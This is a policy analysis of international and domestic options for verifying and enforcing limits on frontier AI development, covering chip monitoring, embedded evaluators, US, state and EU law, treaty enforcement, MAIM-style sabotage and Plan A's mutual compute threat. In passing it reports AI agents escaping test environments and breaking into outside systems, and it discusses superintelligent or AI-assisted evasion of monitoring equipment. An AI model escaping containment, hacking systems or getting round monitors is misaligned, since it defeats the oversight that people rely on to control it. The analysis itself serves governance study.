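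The table compares the main methods. The figures in years are Scher and Thiergart's.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering and counting chips | Chips missing from a declared site | Under 1 year | Misses sites that nobody declared |
| Satellites | Large data centers and their power supplies | Under 1 year | Can't tell AI data centers from others |
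| Matching power use to a known pattern | A change from approved work | Under 2 years | Inspectors must see the code at first to learn the pattern |
| Cameras and guarded exits | Chips that someone removes, adds or alters | Under 2 years | Foreigners must have a permanent view inside |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Attempts to connect chips for a large run | Under 1 year | Better training methods could get around them |
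| Location signals | A chip that has moved | 2–4 years | A thief who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Re-running samples | False records of training | 1–5 years | Needs a data center that both sides trust |
| Secure processors beside chips | Forbidden work on a chip | 2–5 years | Either side might build in a secret way to control them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Could start now | Few people may know, and they may be afraid to talk |

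Scher and Thiergart designed these checks to catch humans who cheat. They think a superintelligent system that tried to get around the checks would probably succeed.

### Checking research

Research leaves much less evidence than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret group would eventually need more hardware, which would make it easier to notice.

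Scher lists 28 ways to check a ban on research and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be best at finding secret projects. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An international judge could approve searches, and agents could pretend to recruit for a secret project to see who was willing to join. Scher also lists lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening people.

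At known laboratories, auditors could work on site full time, as federal inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI could read all of a laboratory's code and report only whether it had found forbidden research. That would ease the inspection dilemma if the AI was competent and nobody had tricked it.

Inspectors could review training on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. If a secret group invented a better algorithm on eight hidden chips and then used it on a large monitored cluster, inspectors might notice the algorithm. This check is useful because it can work even if inspectors never find the group.

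These checks would restrict researchers' freedom. Scher thinks tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier research. Some might have to register their plans in advance, submit results before publishing them, and work in secure rooms on computers that record what they do. Those who broke the rules could go to prison. Scher informally guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Governments could also abuse the system for surveillance or political repression, and badly written rules could stop research that nobody meant to ban.

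Scher doesn't say which research to restrict and is unsure how easily countries could check a ban. The hardest problem would be secret data centers, especially once AI can do the research by itself. Today a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, but later it might need only chips, which would leave fewer people to report it. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 63 percent with 100 people and about 10 percent with ten.

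### How long a hidden project would have

Suppose the blocs ban training runs as large as 10²⁶ operations. A has 235,000 possible hiding places, as the United States does, and B's inspectors visit 2,650 of them a year. A's government secretly spreads a run of that size over 131 sites. With existing methods, the run takes 24 months. The inspectors' chance of finding a site before it ends is roughly:

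chance of discovery ≈ 1 − 0.05^(length of run in months ÷ 24)

The chance of discovery is 95 percent over the full 24 months. It reaches 50 percent after about five and a half months, so A will probably finish undiscovered only if the run takes less time than that.

More chips wouldn't help A. Twice as many sites would finish the run in half the time, but each visit would be twice as likely to find one. Better methods do help, because they reduce the total amount of work. Suppose AI researchers in A first spend a year or two improving the training method on a few well-hidden chips. Parshall uses a rate of 50 percent a year for gains in efficiency under strict controls, and threefold a year for today's pace. The table shows how long the run would then take and how likely the inspectors would be to discover it:

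| Research before the run | Methods improve 1.5 times a year | Methods improve 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months, 95% | 24 months, 95% |
| One year | 16 months, 86% | 8 months, 63% |
| Two years | 11 months, 74% | 2.7 months, 28% |

If automated research made methods ten times as efficient each year, two years of such progress would shorten the run to about a week. Inspectors would then have about a 3 percent chance of discovering the run. To raise that chance back to 95 percent, they would have to make two years' worth of visits, about 5,300, during that week.

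This example leaves out some things that would help B and some that would hinder it. The 131 sites need about 2,100 chips, and good sales records might show that these were missing before anyone visited a site. An electrician might also reveal a site. But A's government might learn of a visit in time to empty the building, and B would need time to confirm what it had found and decide how to respond.

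A 95 percent chance of discovery may still not be enough to deter A. Parshall uses a simple rule from the theory of inspections, under which a rational government cheats only if:

chance of discovery < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If A thinks the gain from success would be nine times the loss from the penalty, B needs at least a 90 percent chance of catching A to deter it. If A expects to dominate the world, the gain could be far larger than any penalty B can threaten.

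### Comparison with nuclear inspection

Much of the routine of nuclear inspection could also be used for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's declarations are correct and complete. AI inspectors would do the same by counting the chips at declared sites and searching for undeclared sites. AI Frontiers points out that Russian and American inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads by hand for more than two decades, even when relations were poor. But governments might not use their inspection rights. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members request short-notice inspections of any facility in a member country, but no member has ever requested one.

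AI inspection differs most from nuclear inspection in what inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can confirm. Nobody has a comparable way to show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. An H100 chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. Even if inspectors secured every chip in a building, they could still miss a copy of a model that someone had taken out as a file.

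Even nuclear inspectors can't be sure of catching a cheat. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites IAEA assessments that put the chance of detecting a covert weapons attempt at about 90 percent. A secret bomb program usually takes years, which gives inspectors many chances to notice it, but a hidden AI project with good enough methods might give inspectors only weeks.

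### What could start now

Governments could already register and count chips, watch large sites by satellite and protect whistleblowers. They could also put inspectors inside laboratories if they were willing to expose their secrets. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the US government use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

The methods that reveal less will take longer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that countries could check compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, but one of its schemes would require new verification hardware in the data centers. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the plan's monitoring technology would take one to two years. Secure processors beside each chip could take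 up to five years.

Governments can fund this work before they agree on any limit. If they wait until they want an agreement, and building the tools then takes two years, AI time horizons will grow about a hundredfold during those two years at the current pace measured by METR.

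## What companies and their own governments can enforce

B's inspectors need permission to enter a laboratory in A, but the company that runs it doesn't, and A's government can send in its own police. Either could slow the work without waiting for a treaty, so B may have to hope that people in A deal with the danger themselves. How much they can do depends largely on when their rules start to apply, because rules that cover only sales don't apply to a system that a developer keeps for its own research.

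### A company's promises

In 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited that decision in November when it organized a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

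No outsider could have held Anthropic to the original promise. The company wrote the policy, judged its own compliance and was free to change the text. A developer is more tempted to change such a policy as the promise comes closer to putting it at a disadvantage. For example, a developer that is three months ahead and stops for six months ends up three months behind.

A pause by one developer may also do little good. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 percent. If one developer stops for good, the chance falls to about 14.3 percent. But if that developer's example had kept the other three careful, and their chances rise to 7 percent each without it, the combined chance is about 19.6 percent, which is worse than if nobody had stopped.

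Amodei believes a careful company has this kind of influence. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing from a few candidates. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

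He is describing his own strategy, but one recent case fits it. Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (2026). Giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, though, and rivals may be slower to copy a practice that sets them back by months.

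Competition can also affect how a company treats warnings from its own staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman has since said that OpenAI will delay its stock market listing until it can "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

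### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company can at least tell outsiders whether it is keeping its promises. Amodei's September commitment, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), makes them responsible for verifying safety practices, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. As written, the commitment covers training and internal use, which many official rules do not.

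Anthropic announced on October 15 that the work had begun. Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and they can use internal tools with about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR decides whether to publish its conclusions, and Anthropic says it can't block them. The company can still make METR remove details in certain sensitive categories, and it decides which details qualify. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

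The terms used to be stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication. It didn't block the review or remove anything from it. But it removed most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was going, so the right to redact matters most where commercial secrets are at stake.

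METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research carried a very low risk of catastrophe. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also pointed out that the report had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all the work itself.

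A month before Anthropic announced the new terms, Gyges argued that METR cannot be a real check on the company because it has too few staff, its people are too close to the industry, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR does, however, refuse donations even from individual employees of frontier developers.

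The hardest objection to answer is that the evaluators lack authority. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can publish a warning, which might embarrass Anthropic or prompt a government to act, but it can't stop a training run. Companies can also choose which outsiders to admit. White reports that Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing.

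A more basic difficulty, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, giving a personal view, wants evaluators to spend their time producing evidence and to publish as much of it as they can. If they published only verdicts, outsiders could not tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, adds that evaluators' methods are inconsistent, so their results are hard to compare. She also warns that testing a model by itself may miss what it can do with better supporting software.

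Cotra thinks companies should keep slowing down on their own when they need to, but she expects that reducing the risk for good will probably take technical standards enforced across the industry. No company can impose standards on its rivals. Anthropic has set itself a December 15 deadline to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

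### What American law reaches

The US government could go much further than METR can, but Congress has not passed a law limiting the capability of the systems companies may train. The table shows how far the main instruments reached in early December 2026, including the European Union's, which also apply to American companies that sell there.

| Instrument | Is it binding? | Training | Internal use | Release |
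|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing before release | No | No | No | Yes |
| Export controls of June 2026 | Yes | No | Only by foreign nationals | Yes |
| White House Accord | No | Yes, through monitoring and audits | Probably | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Very little | Yes, through risk reports | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Very little | Much as in California | Yes |
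| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | Partly, but lawyers disagree | Lawyers disagree | Yes |

Federal testing happens mostly in the weeks before a release. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any licensing requirement.

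Suppose a developer in A uses a new model for its own research for 90 days before selling it. Under a rule like this one, officials first see the model after 60 days, when it may already have helped to design its successor. If the developer never sells the model, officials might never see it. Brinsa makes a similar point about disclosure, arguing that when a model helps build the next one, oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its public announcement.

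Outsiders also know little about how the framework works. In September, a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish it. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026), objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

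Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could act quickly without a new law. It was worried about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had told the White House that users might be able to get around the model's safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that officials spent a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. When that failed, the Commerce Department used export controls.

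A US government letter told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. The article argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar models remained available elsewhere. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, discusses the unprecedented controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

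The episode is good evidence that a home government can stop a powerful company from selling a model, but weaker evidence about development at home. The order covered internal use only because some of Anthropic's researchers are foreigners, and it did not forbid the company from training a stronger model. Officials also acted on a problem that became known after the public release. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 for its own staff, Amazon might never have had reason to worry about its safeguards.

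Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October that the order and the export controls had together created a licensing system in practice, even though the order disclaims one. Such a system gives officials a good deal of influence over developers that need to sell their models, but less over a developer that can wait to sell or that the government itself is paying.

### The White House Accord

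On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

The Accord covers training as well as release. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks each company to set up four layers of control:

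1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this work.

The companies also agreed to keep their models from breaking into other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents. But the Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reports.

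The task force began work in October with a 120-day deadline. It told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company has until December 31 to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

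A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The schedule is also awkward, because companies have to hire their auditors before the minimum standards are due. The audit would check how well a company monitors its models, so a company with excellent monitoring could pass even a strict audit while training a system far more capable than anyone else's, which is the situation B fears.

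The Accord could still lead to something stronger, since its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. If legislators do that, they will find auditors already at work and at least some experience of what those auditors can see. In May, by contrast, the advocacy group Secure AI Now complained in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that no federal framework dealt with what was happening inside the laboratories. AI agents there often had permissions similar to those of human employees, and METR knew of no company that strictly required people to oversee them.

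### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies' internal use of AI models more directly than any federal rule. It requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades human oversight. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

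A state official should therefore learn something about a system even if the company never sells it. But the company writes the assessment, and the law sets no limit on what it may train. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is another weakness, since several of the strongest Claude models of 2026 were trained with fewer.

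New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version largely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Neither law requires a company to get permission before a training run.

These laws may not last in their present form. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*). AGORA listed the proposal as not yet enacted. If Congress passed it without an equivalent duty to report on internal use, it would remove the clearest American requirement that applies before a company releases anything.

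### The EU AI Act and its research exemption

The EU AI Act has larger penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of their yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

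Some of the Act's duties begin before a model is on sale. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which may happen before training ends. It must then assess and reduce the risks from developing the model as well as from selling and using it. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its preamble suggests that a model a company uses only internally may not count as being on the market, unless that use is essential to a product or affects people's rights.

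The conflict between these provisions began to matter in practice after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. By October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such tests because of its research exemption. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

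No court has settled the question, and both readings have some support in the text. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to get out. The Commission can reply that a duty to reduce risks from development would mean little if development were exempt.

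If the lawyers are right, the Act would hardly apply to a system that stays inside an American laboratory. If the Commission is right, it could punish a company over such a system if the company also sells models in Europe, as most of the leading companies do. Either way, the EU's power over an American developer comes from the European market. The EU is the home authority only for European developers, whose buildings it can also enter.

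### The government's conflict of interest

The governments with the most authority over leading developers also have the most to gain from their success. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. At a summit in India in February, the American delegation promoted exports of American AI and rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The priority access in the June framework creates a similar conflict of interest, because officials who review a powerful model may also want to use it. Trump has also shown interest in the government owning shares in major AI companies, according to an unsigned article on Puresource News, which is weak evidence. A government that held such shares would lose money whenever it slowed those companies down.

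Earlier restrictions show how this can affect B. The June controls cut foreigners, including defenders, off from two of the best American models. The stated purpose was security, but a government that kept such controls in place for years would be protecting its own lead. B would then have worse tools for hardening, while nothing slowed the research in A.

China's government has similar interests. White reports that after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused American organizations of "fearmongering", and China said it had no plans to slow its own development.

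The best reply to this pessimism is that governments also want to stay in charge at home. White reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, said in the same month that AI could threaten the Chinese Communist Party, partly through cyberattacks. A government that worries about its hold on power has a strong reason to keep control of any system that could challenge it. In the United States, a House committee met with Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face in September to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of their AI. The administration praises self-policing, but it also pulled a leading American model from the market within days of its release, even though this somewhat weakened the lead it wants to keep.

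These statements and actions suggest that A's government would act against a system it believed was out of control. Its own people would be in danger first, so its interests here are close to B's. But it would still need to learn of the danger in time, and most of its current rules give it little information before a system is released.

Fear of losing control gives a government much less reason to restrain an obedient system. If a developer in A built an AI that did whatever A's government wanted and put A years ahead, the government would have strong reason to protect the project. It could hide the work from foreign inspectors, exempt it from domestic audits, and fund it so the developer never had to sell anything. B would then be dealing with A's government itself, and no one in A would have the authority to stop that government. Chen's concern for the Party could even lead China to move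 its best AI under tighter state control, which might make an accident less likely and also make the system more useful against other countries.

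## Who could enforce limits on a foreign power

If A's own government is behind a dangerous project, anyone who wants to stop it has to do so from outside. People who write about AI governance have four main candidates in mind:

| Enforcer | Source of its power | What it has to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | Its members' promise to act against a cheat | Whether a country has broken the rules | A powerful member blocks the decision or leaves |
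| Coalition that controls the chip supply | Factories and machines that are very hard to replace | Where every chip goes after its sale | A has enough chips already, or learns to make its own |
| Rival that threatens sabotage | The ability to wreck A's data centers | Which project is dangerous, where it is and how close it is to success | A defends the site, or the attack starts a war |
| Single actor with a decisive lead | A decisive strategic advantage | What everyone else is building | It abuses its power, or loses control of its own system |

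### A treaty body

The November 2025 draft agreement spells out what would happen to a country that broke its limits. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would handle disputes in this order:

1. A country that suspects another notifies both the suspect and the council. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection. Once the council calls for one, the suspect has 24 hours to open the site. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.
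3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

Protective Actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues describe them as a last resort. Except in an emergency, countries would first try steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacking country would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The draft also allows Protective Actions against countries that never signed.

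A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, which implies that the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. But any member with "credible evidence" could launch an attack without a prior vote, and the council would review it afterward. In that respect, the draft makes it easier to attack a suspected data center than to inspect it. The two countries would still have other sources of information, because each would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the coalition's inspectors collected.

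The treaty body would have no army. The United States and China could act together against a small country, and few governments could hold out against both. If one of those two broke the treaty, enforcement would depend on whether the other was willing to fight. The treaty would still help by settling in advance which acts justify a response, making it harder for a country that broke it to claim that it had been attacked without cause.

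### Control of the chip supply

A coalition that controls chips can put pressure on a country without crossing its border. Under the draft agreement, members could normally buy AI chips from each other, but suppliers would normally refuse to sell to outsiders. The coalition could also stop outsiders from renting its chips over the internet. Members would be more cautious about selling chipmaking machines, even to each other, because chips last only a few years but a factory can keep producing them for much longer. The council could cap yearly chip production to keep any member from stockpiling chips, then leaving the agreement and racing ahead.

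An embargo would take time to work. Suppose that A loses access to new chips, and a quarter of its existing ones wear out each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Each year, then, what A can achieve with its remaining chips changes by a factor of:

share of chips still working × improvement in methods = 0.75 × 3 = 2.25

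A could still train better models every year, though more slowly than if it could buy chips. The draft's ban on research would not help, because a country outside the agreement would have no duty to obey it. China also has its own growing chip industry, which would further weaken an embargo.

The United States and China can each use supply chains to put pressure on the other. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how the United States eased its controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, while China suspended its export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026. Washington then tightened its limits on advanced chips just before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary. A country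 is unlikely to trust that limiting its AI research will get it chips if the supply also depends on the latest trade talks.

Chip controls are also much less useful against the country that leads the coalition. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would have to act together to cut off the United States, which they rely on for defense.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rival powers can restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Applied to the two blocs, it works like this:

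1. A starts a project that could give it lasting dominance.
2. B finds out by spying.
3. B decides that it is in danger whatever happens. If A loses control of the system, everyone may die, and if A keeps control, A can dominate B.
4. B damages the project, using stronger methods if the milder ones fail.
5. A expects all of this, so it never starts the project, or it lets B inspect its work to show that it is harmless.

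B's mildest option is covert sabotage. An insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might make chips fail more often, so that the finished model is worse than A expected. This stage is modeled on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If sabotage isn't enough, B can openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or nearby power plants. The next step is missile strikes on data centers, followed in the worst case by threats against targets unrelated to AI.

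Hendrycks and colleagues believe this already describes relations between the AI superpowers. To keep the standoff stable, they want each side to know in advance how the other would escalate. They also want large data centers built far from cities, inspections to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service, and chips kept away from terrorists and small pariah states, which may not respond to threats. They see the standoff as a way to buy time and give both sides a reason to accept inspections, and they don't want it to last for decades.

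Deciding when to act is a serious problem. Everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, but AI research has no comparable event. AI has gradually taken over more of the research at leading companies, without any single day on which a dangerous project began. If B ignores each small step, A can eventually reach superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues count setting thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which have no final solution.

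Covert sabotage is also a weak deterrent. A will simply replace its chips if it thinks they failed by chance, and if B takes responsibility, A will look for the weakness and fix it. Sabotage could also make A's system more dangerous, since poisoned data might leave a model just as capable but harder to control.

B also needs a target. Hendrycks and colleagues point to a correlation of more than 95 percent between training compute and performance on standard tests, which suggests that a dangerous project would need an enormous, visible site. That assumption was fair in early 2025 but is weaker now that Anthropic has trained some of the world's best models with less compute than outsiders had estimated. Research still uses many chips, but if A could take the last step on a small cluster, B might not know where to strike.

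MAIM's threat doesn't have to be certain to be useful, because even a moderate chance of losing a data center worth tens of billions of dollars gives A a reason to talk. Scher and colleagues also rely on the threat of force, and their draft agreement could be seen as an attempt to give MAIM written rules. But AI progress has sped up since March 2025, and there is no well-known case of a government sabotaging a rival's frontier project. Perhaps nobody has come close enough to dominance yet, or the threat is weaker than its supporters think. Successful covert sabotage would also be hard for outsiders to see.

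### The conflict with hardening

Sabotage deters A only if B can get through A's defenses, and hardening makes that more difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues see this problem with data centers, and they want "formal understandings" that nobody will fortify large ones. They draw an analogy to missile defenses, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in 1972 because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. They also doubt that fortification would work. Burying a data center would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still damage it.

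The conflict with general hardening is an inference from their argument, not part of it. By their account, one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. Thorough hardening of the world's software would find and fix many such flaws, and B could no longer spy on A's projects. Guarding the power grid would also protect the plants that supply A's data centers. If A spends $10 billion on protecting its AI projects, B can break through for $5 billion at a balance of 0.5 but needs $30 billion at a balance of 3.

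Hardening would probably block the quiet methods first. Missiles would still work against a building above ground, so B might have to choose between doing nothing and something close to an act of war. Very strong defenses against hackers could therefore make disputes over AI more likely to turn violent.

The blocs could try to harden everything except their largest data centers. Each might give the other a way to switch off its chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention as a joint off-switch. But criminals or a misaligned system might learn to use or disable any opening that lets bloc B shut down bloc A's chips.

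### Plan A's mutual threat

The AI Futures Project's Plan A deliberately creates this kind of exposure. In the version Tom Davidson describes in his Forethought post, the United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada, within America's reach. The chips run only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from the other side. If China discovers that the United States has broken the deal, it stops sending the messages and destroys the data centers, and the United States can do the same if China breaks it.

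The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction. The plan needs such a drastic threat because it creates an overhang that would let a cheat reach superintelligence very quickly. The threat has to cover chip factories and robots too, or the cheat could soon rebuild what it had lost. Each side would therefore keep these in special zones that the other could easily destroy.

Davidson doubts that the threat would work, for three reasons. One is that the victim has to detect the violation fast. Several days could be too long, because by then the cheat might have superintelligence or have copied its models and methods to a safe place. A cheat could also set millions of AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards that stop them from doing this, but he notes that people also have to study those weaknesses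 to repair them.

If one country cheats, the other has to destroy the cheater's compute fast. The cheater could have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips beforehand, and it could fly in troops to defend its data centers while disrupting the other side's forces. Keeping each country's military away from its own data centers would help. The arrangement gets harder with three powers. If Europe caught up and put some data centers within America's reach and the rest within China's, neither country could destroy all of Europe's compute alone. China and Europe could then cheat together, and the United States could not stop them.

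What worries Davidson most is whether the victim would choose to act. All three conditions have to hold, so if their chances are independent, they multiply:

chance that the threat is carried out in time = chance of detection × chance of destruction × chance of choosing to act

Even if each chance is 90 percent, the result is only about 73 percent.

### Why it differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works when neither side attacks. Plan A needs the victim of cheating to start the destruction. The table gives invented values for how well off B would be after each choice, where 100 is B's position in peacetime:

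| Situation | B strikes | B holds back | What the arrangement needs B to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence: A has not attacked | 0 | 100 | Hold back |
| Plan A: A has secretly broken the deal | 40 | 80 if A keeps control of its system, 0 if it doesn't | Strike |

In the first row, B's own interest keeps the peace. In the second, a strike costs B its data centers, factories and robots, because A will destroy them in return. If B holds back, it keeps them and joins the race from behind. With these numbers, B gains by striking only if:

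40 > 80 × (1 − chance that A loses control)

That is true only if B puts the chance above 50 percent. A leader who puts it at 20 percent would do better to race. The threat therefore depends on both governments staying very worried about misalignment for as long as the deal lasts. Presidents change, and public support for a pause may fade.

When A cheats under Plan A, B still has nearly everything to lose by retaliating, whereas a country that has suffered a nuclear attack may have little left to lose. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the physical economy would be far greater.

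China would have a further reason to hesitate, because carrying out its threat would worsen its position in the next race. Just before the strikes in 2040, the United States would have somewhat less than twice China's compute. Both countries would keep some chips in storage, out of reach of the threat, in about the same proportions as before the deal. After the strikes, those reserves would leave the United States with ten times as much compute as China.

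Davidson suggests that countries could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centers as soon as they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of two economies. It would also conflict with recent diplomacy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

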